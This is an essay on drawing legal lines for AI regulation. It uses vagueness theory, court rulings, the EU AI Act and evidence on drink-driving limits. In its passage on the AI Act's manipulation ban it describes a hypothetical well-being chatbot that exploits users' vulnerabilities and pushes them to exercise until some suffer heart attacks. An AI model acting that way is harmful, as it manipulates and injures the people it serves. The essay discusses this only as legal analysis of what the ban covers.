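People discover some boundaries, such as the boiling point of water, and choose others, such as the voting age. The sorites paradox is about the first kind. It gives strong grounds for thinking that nobody will find the exact hour at which an AI system becomes self-improving, however carefully they study the system or the meaning of "self-improving".

Suppose a legislature defines a self-improving system as one that does more than 5,000 of every 10,000 research hours. Premise 2 is then false only when k is 5,000, because the legislature drew the line there. The ordinary word "self-improving" remains as vague as before, but the paradox does not arise for the new legal term, just as it does not arise for a voting age of eighteen.

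A numerical threshold can still leave doubts about how to measure. Endicott cites an Ontario rule against catching any bullfrog whose tibia is shorter than five centimetres. He asks about a frog with one tibia above the limit and one below, and about a curved tibia that measures four centimetres with a ruler and six with a tape. Similarly, regulators would have to decide whether an hour counts as human work if a person spent it approving whatever the AI proposed. But further rules can settle most of these doubts in advance.

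After escaping the paradox, the legislature still has to give reasons for its line. In conversation, somebody who announces that "child" will mean anyone under eighteen need not show that childhood really ends at eighteen. The *Vagueness* entry suggests judging such definitions by their simplicity, by how much ordinary usage they preserve and by how fruitful they are. A law needs more support because it attaches penalties to the definition. The company at 5,001 hours can fairly ask why the law counts research hours at all and why the limit is near 5,000 instead of near 500.

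No one can reasonably demand to know why the limit is 5,000 and not 5,001, because all four theories imply that no such reason is available to anyone. In later work, Raffman describes a vague word as having many permissible stopping places, all of them arbitrary. A competent speaker considering younger and younger ballerinas may stop saying "old" at 33 or at 32, and a colleague who stops elsewhere makes no mistake. A legislature has the authority to choose one permissible stopping place and make it binding on everyone.

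Raffman's *Vagueness in Law* (2016) argues that courts have to draw sharp boundaries between nearly identical cases because they apply law to phenomena without sharp divisions, not because legal language is vague. If so, exact wording answers the charge that a line is impossible but does not answer the neighbouring-cases objection. Endicott adds that precision can itself be arbitrary when it departs from the reasons behind the law. For example, a system that does 4,900 hours but chooses the direction of the research may be more worrying than one that does 5,100 hours of routine testing. This is the wrong-measure objection, and the remedy is a better measure.

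### The continuum fallacy

People commit the continuum fallacy when they infer, from the lack of a sharp boundary between two things, that the two don't really differ. One example is "Nobody can say when AI-assisted research becomes self-improvement, so the idea of self-improvement is meaningless." Another is the opposite inference, that code completion must already be a form of what campaigners fear. Both depend on the tolerance premise. People can tell noon from midnight without knowing when dusk begins, and S(1) differs enormously from S(10,000) even if nobody can find the step that divides them.

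Slippery-slope arguments often have the same flaw. Asgeirsson discusses the best-known case, in which opponents of abortion argue that if it were permissible soon after conception, it would be permissible a day later, and so on until just before birth, so it can't be permissible even soon after conception. But the same reasoning would show that nothing is ever permissible. Better slippery-slope arguments rely on evidence about what people will do. Someone might argue that a company allowed to reach 5,000 hours will drift to 6,000 because its rivals are doing so and inspectors grow used to it. Whether that argument succeeds depends on facts about companies and inspectors, not on the vagueness of a word.

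Not every objection to thresholds commits the continuum fallacy. A critic can argue that 0.99 × 10^25 and 1.01 × 10^25 operations are too close to be treated so differently without denying that 10^23 differs from 10^26.

### The self-torturer

Small steps cause a different problem when someone has to act on them one at a time. White (2015) observes in *The Problem of Self-Torture* that people often face choices in which each act does little harm but repeating it does a great deal. The philosopher Warren Quinn (1990) invented the standard example in *The puzzle of the self-torturer*.

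A man agrees to wear a medical device that passes an electric current through his body. Its dial has 1,001 settings, from 0 (off) to 1,000, so close together that he cannot feel the difference between one and the next. Each week he may try any of the settings, after which the dial returns to where it was. He may then leave it there or advance it by one, and he receives $10,000 for each advance. He may never turn it back. Every week he has the same good reason to advance, since he gains $10,000 and feels no worse. If he keeps going to 1,000, he ends up with $10 million and in so much pain that he would gladly give back all the money to return to 0.

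Quinn concluded that the man should choose a stopping point in advance and keep to it, even though one more step will still look like an improvement when he gets there. This conflicts with the standard theory of rational choice, under which people should do whatever is best at each moment given what they want.

One can defend the standard theory by denying that the steps are harmless. Frank Arntzenius and David McCarthy imagine that the man describes each setting on many occasions and records his descriptions. He might call one setting "moderately painful" 3.7% of the time and the next one 4% of the time. The difference is evidence that the second setting is slightly more painful, and at some setting the extra pain will stop being worth $10,000.

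Tenenbaum and Raffman, in *Vague Projects and the Puzzle of the Self-Torturer*, answer with the example of a smoker. Suppose each cigarette carries the same small, independent chance of starting a cancer. The hundredth cigarette is then no riskier than the first, and there is no tipping point, yet a lifetime of smoking is very likely to end in disease. If the chance were one in 1,000 per cigarette, smoking a thousand would bring the total risk to about 63%.

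Their own solution treats the self-torturer's goal of a life relatively free of pain as a vague project, meaning that no single step completes or ruins it. The project permits him to stop somewhere in a fuzzy range of settings, even when one more step would better serve his momentary preferences, so he doesn't need Quinn's fixed stopping point. He is irrational only if he never uses this permission.

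In *Tenenbaum and Raffaman on Vague Projects, the Self-Torturer, and the Sorites*, Elson thinks the puzzle is an ordinary sorites and the standard theory survives it. The tolerance premise is that if one advance is worth $10,000, so is the next. The first advance is clearly worth the money and the last clearly isn't, so the advances stop being worth it somewhere, though it is vague where. Elson calls this a practical sorites because the person in it can't just answer "it's borderline." He borrows an example from Richard Tuck, in which a shepherd wants to build a cairn by nightfall but never begins, because he reasons at every moment that one stone fewer will make no difference.

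A government that considers AI models one at a time is in a similar position if each new model brings clear benefits and a slight increase in risk, and if it cannot recall a model once copies have spread. It can always find that the next model is hardly more dangerous than the last and put off regulating until the one after. Tenenbaum and Raffman's permission to stop helps little here. One person with a settled aim may be able to rely on it, but dozens of competing companies, each free to stop at any point in a fuzzy range, have good reason to let another company stop first.

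Quinn's advice to fix a limit in advance suits AI companies better, because a limit that binds all of them does not depend on anyone noticing that a particular step is the fatal one. When the industry reaches the limit, the next model will look almost exactly like the last, and companies will complain that the limit is arbitrary. The people who set it could have predicted that complaint, because successive models would have looked just as similar at any other point they might have chosen.

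## How do courts apply laws written in vague words?

Legislatures often use inexact terms, forbidding "dangerous driving" or requiring "reasonable care", and leave judges to work out what the words cover. This method might appeal to people who think every numerical AI threshold is arbitrary, but courts limit how vague a prohibition can be.

### Core and penumbra

In 1958, the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart imagined a law banning vehicles from a park. He called the clear cases, such as cars, the core of the word's meaning, and the doubtful cases, such as bicycles and roller skates, its penumbra. A judge can know everything about a roller skate and still not know whether the ban covers it. Hart thought that judges who decide such cases make a little new law.

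Endicott points out that Hart's critics mostly attacked the idea of a core, not that of a penumbra. Lon Fuller, for example, asked whether the ban on vehicles in the park would stop a town from mounting a working army truck there as a war memorial. The truck is clearly a vehicle, yet the ban hardly seems aimed at it. In Endicott's account, a vague word applies to whatever is sufficiently similar to its paradigms, or plain examples, and deciding what counts as "sufficiently" takes a judgement of value. The mounted truck is mechanically similar to a car but doesn't pose the same danger to people in the park, so a court would have to judge how much each of these facts matters.

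Endicott also argues that no legal system can get rid of vagueness. A legislature can replace "large bullfrog" with a length in centimetres, but it can't list in advance every way of neglecting a child. Exact numbers still leave other doubts. Under the Ontario bullfrog rule, lawyers could dispute whether a "person" includes a company, or whether an employer is liable for frogs that its employees catch. A limit of 10^25 operations would raise similar questions if a developer hired another company to do part of the training. Endicott concludes that judges have a separate duty to settle disputes that the law leaves open.

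### How vague is too vague?

American courts strike down some laws as "void for vagueness". Under the Constitution's guarantee of due process, a criminal law is invalid if it doesn't give ordinary people fair notice of what it punishes, or if it is so lacking in standards that it invites arbitrary enforcement. The notice requirement protects people who are trying to obey the law, while the ban on arbitrary enforcement limits the power of police officers, prosecutors and judges to choose whom to punish.

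The Supreme Court applied both tests in *Johnson v. United States* (2015, reproduced by FindLaw). Samuel Johnson, a convicted felon, had pleaded guilty to possessing a firearm. The offence normally carried up to ten years in prison, but at least 15 for anyone with three earlier convictions for a "violent felony". Congress had defined that term to include burglary, arson, extortion, crimes involving explosives, and any other crime involving conduct that carries a "serious potential risk" of injuring someone. Prosecutors said one of Johnson's earlier offences, possessing a short-barrelled shotgun, fell into the last category.

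The Court struck down the "serious potential risk" clause because it combined two uncertainties. Judges first had to set aside what the defendant had done and imagine the "ordinary case" of the crime. Justice Antonin Scalia asked whether ordinary witness tampering involves offering a bribe or making a threat. Judges then had to decide how much risk was enough, guided only by the four listed crimes, which vary widely in danger. The Court had already decided four cases about the clause without finding a workable test, and lower courts kept disagreeing.

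The government replied that some crimes clearly do pose a serious risk, so the clause had a core in Hart's sense. Scalia answered that a law can be too vague even if it clearly covers some cases. The Court had once struck down a law against grocers charging an "unjust or unreasonable rate", although a thousand dollars for a pound of sugar would surely be unreasonable. Justice Samuel Alito, dissenting, would have upheld the clause and asked how risky the defendant's actual conduct was. The majority thought Congress had not written the clause that way, but it did not object to judging real conduct by an imprecise standard such as "substantial risk".

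Under that distinction, a ban on releasing any AI model that poses "a serious risk of catastrophe" would have a fair chance of surviving a vagueness challenge, because a court could look at tests of the model itself. A ban on training such a model would be more vulnerable, because the model would not exist yet and could not be tested. A judge would have to imagine what that kind of training run ordinarily produces and then estimate how dangerous the resulting model would be. American courts tolerate more vagueness in civil rules for businesses than in criminal law, so a ban backed only by fines would be more likely to survive.

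The European Court of Human Rights tests laws for foreseeability. Under *The Sunday Times v The United Kingdom (No 1)* (1980), a law must be precise enough for people to foresee the consequences of their actions to a reasonable degree, "if need be with appropriate advice". The court accepts that many laws have to be somewhat vague, because rigid ones can't keep pace with changing circumstances. The precision it demands depends partly on the field, how many people the law addresses and who they are. This makes vague AI laws easier to defend, since a frontier developer can afford any legal advice it needs.

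Even so, some wording is too vague for advice to help. In *Hashman and Harrup v. the United Kingdom* (1999), two protesters had disrupted a fox hunt by blowing a horn and shouting. An English court ordered them to be "of good behaviour", which meant avoiding conduct that most of their fellow citizens would think wrong. The European Court of Human Rights held that the order did not specify what they had to stop doing. An order to AI companies to "develop responsibly" would have much the same defect.

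### Counting the cost of a rule

Lawmakers fix the content of a rule, such as a minimum age of 18, in advance. A standard, such as reasonable care, gets its content when somebody applies it. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) treats the choice between them as an economic question about when to acquire information. Lawmakers who write a rule have to find out beforehand what people should do. If they write a standard, the people who must obey it, and later the courts, have to find out in each case.

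In symbols, let R and S be the costs of writing a rule and a standard, r and s the costs of applying each of them once, and n the number of times anyone has to work out what the law requires. A rule usually costs more to write and less to apply, so it is cheaper overall when

n > (R − S) / (s − r).

Suppose a rule costs €10 million to prepare and €5,000 to apply in each case, while a standard costs €1 million to prepare and €50,000 to apply. After 200 cases, the rule is cheaper overall. A speed limit reaches that number almost at once, because drivers consult it millions of times a day and cars on a given road are much alike.

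For frontier AI, by contrast, each version of the law would cover only 90 cases if companies release 30 frontier models a year and the law needs rewriting every three years. At these prices, the rule would cost about €10.5 million and the standard €5.5 million. The models also differ in their training and in the software around them, so a rule that fitted all of them would cost more to write. Each case is large enough to justify a detailed investigation. By Kaplow's reasoning, the safety duties of frontier developers should therefore mostly be standards.

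By contrast, the same reasoning favours a number for deciding who has those duties. Thousands of smaller developers need to know whether the law covers them, and nearly all of them need the same quick answer, which a count of operations can easily give. The AI Act roughly follows this division. It uses a number to pick out the most advanced models, whose providers must then take measures against dangers such as harmful manipulation and loss of human control, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026). The Act doesn't use a number to define when those measures are good enough.

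Standards have two further problems when applied to frontier AI. First, developers know their own expenses better than any regulator, so if the law requires only "reasonable" safeguards, they gain by exaggerating what safeguards cost. Second, courts usually decide what a standard requires after somebody has acted, which is too late if the act was irreversible. A regulator can avoid this delay before release by applying the standard to the finished model, but cannot avoid it before training.

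Kaplow also separates when a law's content is decided from how complex the law is. The common complaint that rules catch harmless cases and miss harmful ones may come only from comparing simple rules with complex standards. A rule can include exceptions and several measures, though this takes more work, and a court applying a standard may consider only one or two facts.

### The ban on harmful manipulation

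The AI Act already contains a prohibition worded as a standard. Article 5 bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to materially distort people's behaviour, if this causes or is reasonably likely to cause "significant harm". The ban has applied since February 2025, and Xinhua reported that enforcement would begin on 2 August 2026. National authorities, the Commission's AI Office and the European Data Protection Supervisor share enforcement, so many officials have to interpret "significant harm" consistently.

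The EU AI Act does not define "significant harm", but the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) lists factors for judging it: how severe the harm is, how many people it affects, how long it lasts, whether it can be reversed, and whether the victims are vulnerable. Several small harms can add up to a significant one, and a harm that would be minor for most adults may be significant for a child.

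The meaning of "significant harm" is narrowed mostly through examples. Death, injury and serious damage to health are significant, while bruises and temporary discomfort generally are not. A well-being chatbot falls under the ban if it exploits users' vulnerabilities and pushes them to exercise without rest until some have heart attacks, even if its provider never intended this. A chatbot that sometimes invents facts usually falls outside the ban if its provider has warned users, built in safeguards and kept it out of sensitive fields such as health.

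This resembles Endicott's account of paradigms and sufficient similarity, except that here officials supply the paradigms. The list of crimes in *Johnson* made the American clause harder to apply, because it mixed different degrees of risk and gave no example of a crime that was not risky enough. The Commission gives examples on both sides of the line, which helps a company much more. Some cases are still borderline, such as a companion app that disrupts a user's sleep for two months. That harm is worse than a bruise and less serious than a heart attack, so under the guidelines the company would have to return to the list of considerations. The guidelines are also non-binding. Only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, and the European Commission says that each case needs its own assessment.

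The newest ban in Article 5 defines the forbidden conduct more specifically. It covers AI systems that produce sexual material depicting children or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their explicit consent. The European Commission's *EU ban on AI 'nudification' apps starts to apply* announced on 2 December 2026 that the ban was in force, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. The ban requires no proof of "significant harm". But *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) quotes conditions for systems not intended to produce such images. Their providers are covered only if the images are a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and the system lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. Lawmakers removed the vagueness about harm but had to accept some about safeguards. The Commission is now consulting on a second set of guidelines.

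### Should a ban on AGI have a fuzzy edge?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Some campaigners who want to ban it define it broadly, as whatever AI companies develop that could lead to human extinction. *The Problem with Defining an "AGI Ban" by Outcome*, a post by a European lawyer, argues that a ban defined this way would be useless, because it couldn't apply until the extinction had happened, and then nobody would be left to enforce it.

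A court can apply the phrase "could lead to extinction" before any harm occurs because the phrase describes a risk, and Article 5 already allows courts to act on risk with the words "reasonably likely". *Johnson* supports a better objection, which is that experts disagree about how to estimate the risk of extinction from a given model, and the definition does not specify how much risk is too much.

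The lawyer's second argument is about incentives. Vague definitions work in ordinary law because society survives the errors, and because the threat of prison keeps people well away from anything that might count as murder. An AGI ban would probably rely on fines, as product-safety law does. Companies would then treat it as multinationals treat tax law, staying technically legal while defeating most of its purpose. The lawyer therefore wants precise triggers, such as a demonstrated ability to replicate or to seize resources, with liability that doesn't depend on fault.

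By contrast, a reader who works in Tokyo said that Japan's tax authority is much readier than Western ones to penalise companies that go right up to the legal limit. It keeps that limit ambiguous and decides for itself when violating the spirit of the law counts as breaking the law. It also publishes answers to questions from companies' lawyers, but does not consider itself bound by an answer that a company exploits in bad faith. The reader conceded that this approach risks corruption and instability, and credited the authority's professionalism with preventing both.

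The reply exposes a weakness in the lawyer's argument, since a company can stop just short of a limit only if it knows where the limit is. But one reader's experience is weak evidence, and uncertainty does not always deter. Suppose a law bans companies from automating "too much" of their AI research. Everyone agrees that the limit lies between 3,000 and 7,000 of every 10,000 hours, with every point equally likely, and no company could automate more than 7,000. The fine is €40 million. Each extra automated hour within the range then adds €10,000 to the expected fine.

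| Value to the company of automating one more hour | Where it stops if the limit is exactly 5,000 | Where it stops if the limit is uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| €8,000 | 5,000 | 3,000 |
| €12,000 | 5,000 | 7,000 |

The first company loses an average of €2,000 for every hour it goes into the doubtful range, so it stays out. The second gains an average of €2,000 an hour, so it goes to the end of the range. An exact limit would have kept the second company at 5,000 hours, because another 2,000 hours would be worth €24 million to it but bring a certain fine of €40 million. An uncertain line therefore deters more than an exact one only if the penalty is large compared with what a company gains by going further. At the frontier those gains may be huge, so a vague ban would need much heavier penalties, which would also deter companies from legal research.

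The lawyer replied to the reader that companies might move their most dangerous projects to countries with looser rules. Japan's method also depends on correcting mistakes afterwards. A tax authority can still collect the money if it decides years later that a scheme broke the law, but a regulator who reaches the same conclusion about an AI model may be too late to recall copies of it.

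## Why does law set exact limits on age, alcohol and speed?

People mature gradually, and drivers become gradually more dangerous as they drink more. Legal limits on age, blood alcohol and speed are therefore open to the same complaint as AI thresholds, that they draw an exact line across a gradual change, yet most people accept them. Part of the case for these limits would support an exact limit on almost anything, but the rest depends on decades of evidence about drivers and teenagers.

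### Holmes and the 59-month loan

In the 1920s, Kentucky charged 20 cents per $100 of debt to record a mortgage, but nothing if the debt was due within five years. Louisville Gas & Electric paid about $37,600 to record a mortgage securing thirty-year bonds, then sued for a refund. In *Louisville Gas & Electric Co. v. Coleman* (1928), the U.S. Supreme Court struck down the tax by five votes to four. Justice George Sutherland, writing for the majority, relied on the neighbouring-cases objection. He wrote that two loans might be identical except that one was due in 60 months and the other in 59, and Kentucky would tax only the first.

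Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes dissented, joined by three colleagues. He argued that a law separating night from day, or childhood from maturity, has to fix a point somewhere. The point seems arbitrary when viewed alone, because it might nearly as well lie a little to one side. But where a line is necessary and logic cannot place it exactly, Holmes thought judges should accept the legislature's choice unless it is "very wide of any reasonable mark". Justice Louis Brandeis listed similar lines that the Court had already upheld, including one that let railways shorter than 50 miles heat their carriages with stoves. American courts have since largely taken Holmes's side on taxes and business regulation.

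Holmes thought the choice of line mattered. He argued that Kentucky could reasonably tax the large transactions of the money market and spare needy people who mortgaged their homes, and that a five-year limit separated the two well enough in most cases. That last point is a factual claim, and it could have been false. His argument therefore answers the objection to the exact number, within some reasonable range, but whether the length of a loan is the right measure depends on the evidence. Sutherland would have let Kentucky charge shorter loans proportionately less. He objected to the jump from no tax to the full tax more than to where the jump fell.

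The need for a line does not mean the line should be a number. Holmes himself mentioned that courts might draw it through successive decisions, as they do when they apply a vague standard.

*Playing by the Rules* (1991), by the legal philosopher Frederick Schauer, explains what an exact number adds to a law. Schauer treats a rule as a generalisation that people follow even in cases where it fails. Suppose a restaurant bans dogs to spare its customers annoyance. The ban is over-inclusive, because it keeps out a placid guide dog, and under-inclusive, because it admits a customer who shouts into a phone. A doorman who ignored the ban whenever it failed to serve its purpose might get both cases right, but the ban would then have no effect on his decisions.

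It makes sense to accept an exact limit's errors if officials would make worse ones using their own judgment. A blood-alcohol limit of 0.08 catches some drivers who can still drive safely and misses some who are dangerous at 0.06. But prosecutors can prove the offence easily, and a police officer's dislike of a driver does not change the reading. People can also plan around a limit they know in advance. It is harder to count equal treatment as a benefit, because two drivers at 0.09 get the same verdict even if one drives much better than the other.

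### From evidence of drunkenness to a fixed offence

Researchers estimate the danger of alcohol by comparing drivers who crash with drivers who don't. In the early 1960s Robert Borkenstein, the inventor of the Breathalyzer, led a study in Grand Rapids, Michigan, that compared thousands of drivers in crashes with others who passed the same places at similar times. A modern successor ran for 20 months in Virginia Beach. Researchers there studied more than 3,000 drivers involved in crashes and two comparison drivers for each, as described in NHTSA's *Drug and Alcohol Crash Risk Study*, from the US road-safety agency. Drivers at 0.15 had 12 times the crash risk of sober ones. (A level of 0.15 means 0.15 grams of alcohol per decilitre of blood.)

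Lower blood alcohol levels raise the risk much less. *Evaluation of Utah's .05 BAC Per Se Law* (Thomas, Blomberg and colleagues, 2022) cites a 2009 analysis which found that a driver at 0.05 is 1.38 times as likely to crash as a sober driver, and a driver at 0.08 is 2.69 times as likely. If the risk rises by the same proportion with each extra 0.001 between those two levels, a driver at 0.080 is only about 2% more likely to crash than one at 0.079. That difference is as small as the one between the two AI models trained with 0.99 and 1.01 × 10^25 operations.

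Driving "under the influence" was an offence in American states before they set numerical alcohol limits, and prosecutors had to prove it with witnesses who had seen the driver stagger or heard slurred speech. Chemical tests entered the law as further evidence. In 1939 Indiana became the first state to adopt a model statute that made a level of 0.15 prima facie evidence of intoxication, meaning enough to prove it unless the driver produced contrary evidence. Indiana Legal Archive's *Drunkenness* recounts that courts could weigh lower readings alongside witness testimony.

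Many drunk-driving statutes divided blood alcohol levels into three zones. A bill before the Alaska Legislature in the early 1960s presumed that drivers at 0.05 or less were not under the influence, and made no presumption between 0.05 and 0.15. Arizona presumed that drivers at 0.15 or above were intoxicated, and either side could rebut the state's presumptions, according to *Validity of Statutory Presumption of Intoxication*, a Michigan Law Review note about a driver who challenged them after testing at 0.20.

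These statutes set two boundaries, like the pair expected for AI red lines in the post on the OECD's site. The legislatures gave the grey zone exact edges, which avoided higher-order vagueness, or uncertainty about where the grey zone itself begins and ends. But the zone was wide enough to include a driver with a blood alcohol level of 0.14, who ran about 12 times the normal risk, and a jury still had to decide that driver's case from testimony.

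*CDC Grand Rounds* describes how states lowered the upper figure to 0.10 from the 1960s onwards. States also changed what the number meant by passing "per se" laws, which make driving at or above the limit itself the offence. Under these laws, the legislature sets a limit instead of trying to find the point at which people become drunk. *Preventing Impaired Driving* explains that prosecutors need no evidence beyond the reading. A driver can rebut a presumption of drunkenness by showing that he was sober enough to drive, but that is no defence under a per se law, so he can usefully dispute only the measurement.

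The vague offence still exists alongside the exact one. Thomas and colleagues note that police can arrest an impaired driver whose reading is below the limit. The AI Act similarly lets the Commission designate models below 10^25. Legislatures also matched the limits more closely to the danger by setting different ones for different people. In Washington State the limit is 0.08 for most adults, 0.04 for commercial drivers and 0.02 for anyone under 21.

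Utah was the first state to lower its blood alcohol limit for drivers to 0.08, in the early 1980s. In 2000 Congress threatened to withhold highway money from states that did not adopt the same limit, and all 50 had adopted it by 2004. Thomas and colleagues cite a review of 14 studies which found that lowering the limit from 0.10 to 0.08 cut alcohol-related crashes, deaths or injuries by 5% to 16%.

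### What happened when Utah chose 0.05

Utah passed a blood alcohol limit of 0.05 for drivers in March 2017, and it took effect on 30 December 2018. Utah is still the only state with a limit that low. The federal evaluation by Thomas and colleagues compared fatal crashes per 100 million miles driven in Utah with the rate in the rest of the country.

| Year | Utah | Rest of the US |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 0.75 | 1.06 |
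| 2016 | 0.86 | 1.08 |
| 2017 | 0.77 | 1.08 |
| 2018 | 0.72 | 1.06 |
| 2019 | 0.69 | 1.02 |

Between 2016 and 2019 the rate fell by 19.8% in Utah and by 5.6% elsewhere. Among the nearby states, it fell by 9.7% in Nevada and 3.8% in Colorado, and rose by 3.1% in Arizona. Thomas and colleagues concluded that the law had "demonstrably positive impacts".

The table supports a weaker conclusion. About four-fifths of Utah's fall came before the law took effect. Publicity may explain some of that, since 27% of drinkers surveyed in 2018 already believed the limit was 0.05. But 2016 was also a bad year by Utah's standards, so part of the fall may have been a return to normal. Utah had 34 fewer fatal crashes in 2019 than in 2016, and by federal estimates only about 11 of those would have involved a driver at 0.05 or above. A drop from 51 such crashes to about 41 could easily be chance.

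Two later studies strengthen the case. *Utah's stricter alcohol limit linked to lasting drop in alcohol-related crashes* (2026), from the insurer-funded safety institute IIHS, covers four years of crashes of every severity. The share involving alcohol fell by nearly 9% after the law took effect, and by 12% to 21% relative to Arizona, Colorado and Idaho. When the pandemic months are excluded, the estimated drop within Utah is larger but no longer statistically significant. The researcher Scott Tippetts worked on both this study and the federal one, so the two are not fully independent.

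Kaigang Li and colleagues compared Utah with its six neighbours, in a study summarised by Elsevier in *Utah's Stricter 0.05 BAC Limit Significantly Reduces Drunk Driving Fatalities* (2026). Deaths involving alcohol fell more in Utah than in those states, while other deaths did not show the same change. We would expect this pattern if the lower limit was responsible, rather than a general improvement in road safety. Together, the studies make it likely that the lower limit reduced drink-driving, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

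The 0.05 limit seems to affect even people whose alcohol levels would be far above it. Li and colleagues found declines at higher alcohol levels too. In 2024, only 6% of Utah's drink-driving arrests were of people between the new limit and the old one, and the average reading was 0.15, according to KSL's *Utah has the strictest DUI law in the country*. In the federal evaluation, 22% of drinkers said they had changed their habits, most often by arranging transport before going out. Someone who books a taxi in advance avoids driving whether they reach 0.06 or 0.15.

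A blood alcohol limit of 0.05% can be a good one even if crash risk does not jump at that level. According to the federal evaluation, crash risk at 0.05% is 38% higher than for a sober driver, and it climbs much faster at higher levels. Supporters of the law sometimes overstate the natural basis for the number, as when David Harkey, the president of IIHS, says that crash risk "spikes noticeably at 0.05%".

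### Drivers on either side of the limit

Those studies examine the effects of moving a state's limit. The economist Benjamin Hansen instead studied drivers who fell just above or just below a fixed limit, using breath-test records from Washington State between 1999 and 2007 (*Punishment and Deterrence*, 2015). Drivers there committed an offence at 0.08 and a more serious one above 0.15, where the minimum jail term for a first offence rose from 24 to 48 hours and the licence suspension from 90 days to a year.

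Leaving out controls for things like age and county, Hansen's model is

y = a + bD + cx + d(xD) + u

where y is 1 if police test the driver again within four years (or the driver refuses a test) and 0 if not, x is the distance of the reading from the limit, D is 1 for drivers at or above the limit and 0 for the rest, and u is everything else that affects the driver. The terms c and d let reoffending rise or fall gradually with blood alcohol, at different rates on the two sides. That leaves b to measure any sudden change at the limit itself.

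This method, called regression discontinuity, works only if people cannot choose which side of the limit they fall on. Drivers can't predict their own readings to a thousandth, and the machine takes two measurements and uses the lower. Hansen found no surplus of drivers just below either limit. Drivers just above and just below 0.08 were also alike in age, sex, race, earlier tests and the chance of having been in an accident.

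About 10% of drivers just under the 0.08 limit were tested again within four years. Being over the limit reduced that rate by about 2 percentage points, a 17% drop by Hansen's estimate. At 0.15 the rate fell by a further percentage point, or 9%. *Do Mild Sentences Deter Crime?* (Tyrefors Hinnerich, Pettersson-Lidbom and Priks, 2016) found a similar effect in Sweden. Drunk drivers just above the alcohol levels at which courts tend to impose prison, usually a month in an open prison or with an electronic tag, later committed fewer crimes than those who got probation.

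Hansen's study confirms the factual half of the neighbouring-cases objection, since drivers just above and just below the limit were alike but Washington treated them differently. Yet the harsher treatment did some good, because it made people less likely to drive drunk again. The result doesn't support 0.08 in particular, as a penalty that began at 0.07 would probably have had a similar effect on drivers just above that level.

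In an earlier version of the paper, Hansen predicted that lowering the limit to 0.05 would save "relatively few lives" and thought penalties that kept rising with blood alcohol would do more. The Utah studies are some evidence against the prediction, but they don't test escalating penalties.

### Eighteen and twenty-one

In *Roper v. Simmons* (2005), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled that a state could not execute someone for a murder committed before the age of 18. Justice Anthony Kennedy, writing for the majority, conceded that young people's immaturity does not disappear when they turn 18, and that some people under 18 are already more mature than some adults will ever be, but he wrote that "a line must be drawn."

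Missouri objected that juries could weigh each defendant's youth individually, so a fixed age was "both arbitrary and unnecessary". Kennedy answered that a brutal crime would tend to overpower the evidence of immaturity in jurors' minds, and noted that the prosecutor had used Simmons's youth against him. Even expert psychologists struggle to tell a passing immaturity from a permanent defect of character, and psychiatrists' own rules forbid them to diagnose antisocial personality disorder in anyone under 18. This is Schauer's argument, applied to a single decision, that a rule will sometimes be wrong but the people who would replace it would be wrong more often or in a worse way.

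Setting the minimum age for execution too high in *Roper* means that a mature 17-year-old murderer spends life in prison, which is a much smaller mistake than setting it too low and killing somebody who was not fully responsible. Kennedy also had to explain why the line should be at 18 when an earlier decision had drawn it at 16. He relied largely on the fact that society already uses 18 for voting, jury service and marriage. That is a sensible way to choose among permissible ages, though it has little to do with when adolescents mature.

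Legal ages can also create sudden changes in risk. In *The Effect of Alcohol Consumption on Mortality* (2009), the economists Christopher Carpenter and Carlos Dobkin compared American death rates just before and just after the twenty-first birthday, when people may legally buy alcohol. They found that deaths jump by about 9% at 21, mainly because of car accidents, suicides and alcohol itself. The legal limit causes this jump, since nothing in human biology produces one at that age, but someone who saw only the death rates might think legislators had set the limit at a natural break.

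### How speed limits are chosen

Speed has no natural break either. The Swedish researcher Göran Nilsson's rule of thumb is that fatal crashes rise with the fourth power of average speed. If traffic speeds up from 50 to 51 kilometres an hour, the rule predicts about 8% more fatal crashes, and the next kilometre an hour adds about 8% again.

American engineers have often set speed limits by measuring how fast cars travel on a free-flowing road, finding the speed that 85% of drivers do not exceed, and rounding it to a convenient number. The method assumes that most drivers judge a road sensibly. If drivers all speed up, a limit set this way rises too. Any limit based on the behaviour of the people it is meant to restrain has the same weakness.

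Penalties for speeding usually start small. Under Germany's 2021 table of fines, a car driver in a town pays €30 for going up to 10 kilometres an hour too fast, €115 for 21 to 25, and €800 for more than 70. Few people care whether 50 kilometres an hour was exactly the right limit when the fine for slightly exceeding it is so low. By contrast, a developer that crosses 10^25 operations takes on a whole set of duties at once.

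In Germany, drivers who commit a series of serious speeding offences within 365 days lose their licences for a month. *Speeding, Punishment, and Recidivism* (Gehrsitz, 2017) compared drivers on either side of that limit and found that suspension made them 20% less likely to reoffend within a year. The sharp cutoff again did some good, even though a second offence after 364 days is not much worse than one after 366.

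### How far the analogy extends to AI

Schauer's reasons for having rules apply to AI at least as well as to alcohol. A developer can estimate a model's training compute before starting, while a drinker can only guess what a breath test will show. Counting operations also takes far less work than investigating what a model might do, and an official who dislikes a company has less room to punish it when the law sets a numerical limit. But a developer can use its estimate to stop just short of the limit, which the drivers in Hansen's study could not do. A similar study of AI would then be comparing companies that had chosen which side of the limit to be on.

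The analogy is weakest on evidence about harm. The curve for alcohol comes from thousands of crashes. No comparable record of disasters exists for AI models at different levels of compute, and regulation of the worst risks is meant to prevent one from accumulating. Even if researchers could treat every new model as one observation, at 30 frontier models a year they would need a century to match the number of crash drivers in Virginia Beach. Tests of a model's hacking skill, like tests in a driving simulator, measure performance under controlled conditions but cannot show how often people will come to harm.

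Alcohol also affects drivers today much as it did in 1964, so Borkenstein's results are still informative. But the same amount of training compute produces different AI models from year to year as methods improve, so a curve relating compute to danger would be out of date before researchers had enough cases to draw it.

A defender of AI thresholds can reply that legislatures set drink-driving limits before they had good evidence. Indiana adopted 0.15 a quarter of a century before the Grand Rapids results, and legislatures lowered the limit over the following decades as they learned more. That is a fair precedent for acting early, but the first limit was lenient, and states could learn from it because they could still correct the law after each crash, however terrible. *Roper*, in which the Court put the line on the cautious side, is the better guide where a mistake might be irreversible.

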